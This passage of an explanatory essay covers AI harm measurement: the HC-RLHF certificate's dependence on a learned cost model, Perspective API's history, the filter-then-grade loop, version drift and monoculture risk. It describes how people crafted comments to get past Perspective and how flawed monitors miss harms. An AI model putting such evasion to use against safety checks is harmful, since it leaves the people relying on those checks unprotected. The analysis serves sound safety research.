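where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from a standard statistical table. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy whose average cost is over the limit is at most δ, a number the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

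The "cost" in this guarantee is the learned cost model's score, and nothing in the proof connects that score to actual harm. Suppose the policy gives 10,000 test answers with an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4, and the developer wants 90% confidence. The upper bound is about −0.45, so the policy passes with a limit of 0. Now suppose 5% of the answers are missed harms, which the cost model scores at −3 when a perfect one would score them at +10. The correct average is then −0.5 + 0.05 × 13 = 0.15, and the policy should have failed. A larger test would not reveal this, because it would only reduce the uncertainty about the cost model's average score.

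A limit of zero also means less here than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from comparisons, without the harmful-or-harmless labels that fix the zero point. A policy with an average cost below zero therefore meets a limit that nobody has tied to a human judgement of what is harmless.

The experiments support the guarantee, though they all measured success with the same learned cost model. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, the chance of 30 successes in 30 trials would be about 4%. In a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

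GPT-4 served as an outside judge on 100 new prompts for a Llama model. It rated the HC-RLHF policy less harmful than the Safe RLHF policy on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. The pessimistic constraint may well have reduced real harm, although chance could just about explain a difference of this size.

The test needs no new human labels, so a developer who reuses one cost model can easily run it on every new policy, and it can catch a policy whose average score has drifted over the limit. But the same cost model scores every policy, so if it misses some kind of harm, none of the certificates rules out that harm.

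The statistics work equally well with human judgements in place of the cost model's scores, and the guarantee then applies to harm as people judge it. If people check 300 randomly chosen responses and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the policy's responses to such prompts are harmful. The next policy needs a fresh sample, because these 300 labels apply only to the policy that produced the responses.

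## What happened when many systems shared one moderation model

When many systems rely on the same harm model, a flaw in it affects all of them, but its owner can also fix the flaw for all of them at once. A shared model can also protect sites that could never have built their own. Perspective API has the longest public record of such sharing. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026.

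### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites moderate comments, and Nieman Lab lists The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as the tool's first testers. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reported that by September critics were warning that the tool could promote the racism and sexism Google wanted to reduce.

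Perspective spread anyway. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

Researchers and developers also began using Perspective for language models. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark, has a language model continue about 100,000 sentence openings and uses Perspective to score the results. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to test their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

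Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) questioned this second use in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. Perspective judges a short text without its context. In their example, "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed," the second sentence looks toxic only if the first is missing. Who wrote the text can matter too. People may accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it refers to, but a language model can't be a member. Perspective's own documentation listed automated moderation, with no person checking the results, as a use to avoid.

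### A tool that checked its own work

Hartmann and colleagues' review of the research covers 241 papers:

| What the paper did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it as one toxicity detector among others | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured online discussion with it, in social science | 50 |
| Filtered training data with it | 29 |
| Criticised it | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (the middle three rows) used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so its errors passed into their findings. The exact counts are a little uncertain because one researcher sorted the papers, mostly from short extracts, and a language model used as a check agreed with about 80% of the classifications.

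The review's most serious criticism is that researchers often used Perspective to check its own work. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop:

1. Researchers label text with Perspective's scores, or remove the text it flags from a training set.
2. Developers train a model on the result, and the model picks up Perspective's errors along with its correct judgements.
3. Researchers grade the finished model with Perspective.
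4. The grader makes the same errors as the labels did, so those errors don't lower the model's grade.

A classifier can give a misleading measure of toxicity in data it has already filtered. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmless documents about gay people and 1,000 that insult them in coded language. The classifier flags 400 of the harmless documents and only 100 of the insulting ones. The developer deletes all 500, leaving 600 harmless documents and 900 insulting ones. The toxic share measured by the classifier has fallen from 25% to zero, but the true share has risen from 50% to 60%. A language model trained on the remaining documents would probably learn the coded insults, and the same classifier would probably miss them in the model's output.

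Human judges can break the loop, as they did for Welbl and colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. They traced it through the literature but did not measure how much error it added. They also note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published a lot about the tool, so the volume of criticism doesn't show that it was worse than its competitors.

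The same loop is a problem when a single company both filters and grades with its own private classifier. Sharing a classifier makes its errors harder to discover, because a second research group that repeats a study with the same classifier will tend to get the same wrong answer.

### When the shared model changed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and told users that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which came with scores from 2020 or earlier. When rescored in February 2023, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

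Some of these changes were clearly corrections. The score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for an unfinished sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for several prompts with unusual compound swear words. These examples come from a list of the largest changes, so they don't show how many of the 10,000 were corrections.

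Corrections to a shared moderation model, even good ones, can make old and new scores hard to compare. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had scored 37 language models as it added them, and it kept the old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of outputs classed as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd although its outputs had not changed. The models at the top barely moved, so a developer looking for the least toxic model would have made much the same choice.

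The remedy is *version pinning*, which means naming the exact version of the harm model behind each score and keeping that version available. If the operator doesn't offer this, Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of scoring and to rescore old outputs instead of copying old scores. Benchmark maintainers can also keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it each time they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too.

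No one will be able to rescore texts with Perspective after it closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Developers of a replacement can compare its scores with these, but the archive won't have scores for text written by new language models.

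### Twenty systems with a 5% risk

Sharing a harm model changes the risk even when the shared model is as good as the separate ones it replaces. Suppose 20 systems each need a harm model, and any model has a 5% chance of a serious hole, meaning a kind of harm it almost always misses. If the systems use separate models with independent holes, the chance that at least one system is exposed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they share one model, the chance is 5%, but a hole exposes all 20 systems.

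| | 20 separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system exposed | 64% | 5% |
| Five or more exposed | 0.3% | 5% |
| All 20 exposed | Practically zero | 5% |
| Expected number exposed | 1 | 1 |

Sharing a model doesn't change the expected number of exposed systems, but it makes them fail together. This is safer when a single failure would be a disaster, such as one that gives out working instructions for a nerve agent, because an attacker facing separate models can try all 20 systems and needs only one to fail. If society could cope with one or two failures but not with 20 at once, separate models are safer.

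Separate models also have an advantage when the error is a false alarm. If a forum blocks someone's harmless comments because of their dialect, they can go to another forum, but that won't help if both use the same classifier. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same point about people turned down for loans or jobs.

However, separate models may each carry more risk than a shared one, because a small forum that gives up the shared model may end up with a worse one. Perspective's record makes this plausible. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which it detected hate speech very poorly under realistic conditions but still beat models built by academics. If 20 systems each used a separate model with an independent 10% chance of a serious hole, two systems would be exposed on average, and the chance of at least one being exposed would be 88%.

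Attackers gain more from fooling a widely shared model, because a trick that works on one site works on every site that uses it. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, show how easily people can find such tricks. They wrote toxic comments, ran them through Perspective and kept those that scored below 0.5, then used what they had learned to write more. Perspective caught only 5% of the toxic examples in the resulting 250-example test, but they had written most of the examples to get past it, so this does not reflect its normal error rate. On 1,000 examples from an existing hate speech benchmark, Perspective had an F1 score of 48, close to the 52 of GPT-3, a general-purpose language model.

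### How far one repair reaches

A repair to a shared model can reach every user at once. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw described the problem publicly, and Vasserman said her team added training examples in which words such as "gay" appeared in harmless sentences. Sites that used Perspective got the new scores without retraining anything. If each site had used its own model, each would have had to find and fix the fault itself.

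The repair was incomplete, since later studies still found that Perspective flagged too much content about LGBTQ people. It also didn't change language models already trained on text that an old version had filtered. Similarly, correcting a training score may not change a policy that has already learned from it.

### Whether separate models fail separately

The 64% figure depends on the holes being unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested a similar assumption on 71 language models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

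These were general knowledge questions unrelated to harm. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed too much coded hate speech, and they tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. A site that switched between these services would keep many of the same problems.

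When the models' failures have partly shared causes, the results fall between the two columns of the table. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a hole that affects all 20 models, perhaps because they learned from the same public dataset, and each model's own additional risk brings its total to 5%. The chance that at least one system is exposed is then 36%, and the chance that all 20 are is 3%. Using 20 suppliers instead of one would reduce the risk of total failure only from 5% to 3%. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, rerunning the same training method on the same sample does little to reduce shared errors, and reducing them substantially takes more data.

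### What could replace Perspective

OpenAI's moderation service is probably the closest substitute. It is free and scores text in 13 fixed categories. Developers can call it through the alias omni-moderation-latest, which stays the same when the model behind it changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading that model and warns that developers may need to recalibrate content rules based on its scores.

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page also lists a version dated 26 September 2024, which developers can pin for as long as OpenAI keeps it running, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only this alias. Pinning prevents unannounced changes in the scores, but it doesn't keep them accurate on new kinds of output. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results only on datasets available when that version came out, so these results don't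 measure its accuracy on text from newer language models.

Another option is an *open-weight* guard, whose weights anyone can download. The operator can't silently retrain or withdraw a copy that a developer has already downloaded. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such guards. Like Jiang and colleagues' model, they take written content rules as input, so sites with different rules could share one.

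The written rules then affect what is measured, so two studies that use the same weights with different rules measure different things. Researchers therefore need to record the version of the rules as well as the model. Hartmann and colleagues think people are no more careful about recording rule versions than they were about model versions. Shared rules can also spread errors. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, and if many sites copy them, they will copy any gaps too.

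Guards also make mistakes in applying written rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models conversations with sets of about 20 rules and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the rules also used invented concepts. The test is strict, since a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time. A filter that only has to decide whether to block a text could do considerably better.

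### The case for a better shared tool

Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective but still want a shared tool, one that the research field owns. A common measure lets researchers compare studies, and groups that can't afford to label their own data can use a free one. Many outside researchers can also test a public tool, which is how they found many of Perspective's faults.

The review by Hartmann and colleagues sets out ten requirements for a replacement for Perspective. The versioning requirement is that researchers record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation and tie the result to a version that others can cite. The validity requirement is that the tool's documentation states what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where that measurement stops applying. Perspective's documentation, for example, might have stated that the tool applied to comments written by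 people but not to text from language models. They judge that no available classifier meets both requirements.

Independence requires that no single company control the tool, so that it can continue if its maker loses interest. It also requires that nobody use the same tool both to label training data and to grade the models trained on those labels. A developer could meet the second requirement today by filtering with one shared model and grading with another, provided the two don't miss the same harms.

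Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines, and suggest that it could hand the project to a group able to maintain it. Meta did something similar with Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, which it transferred to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what a replacement for Perspective would cost, and they know of no lasting way to fund one.
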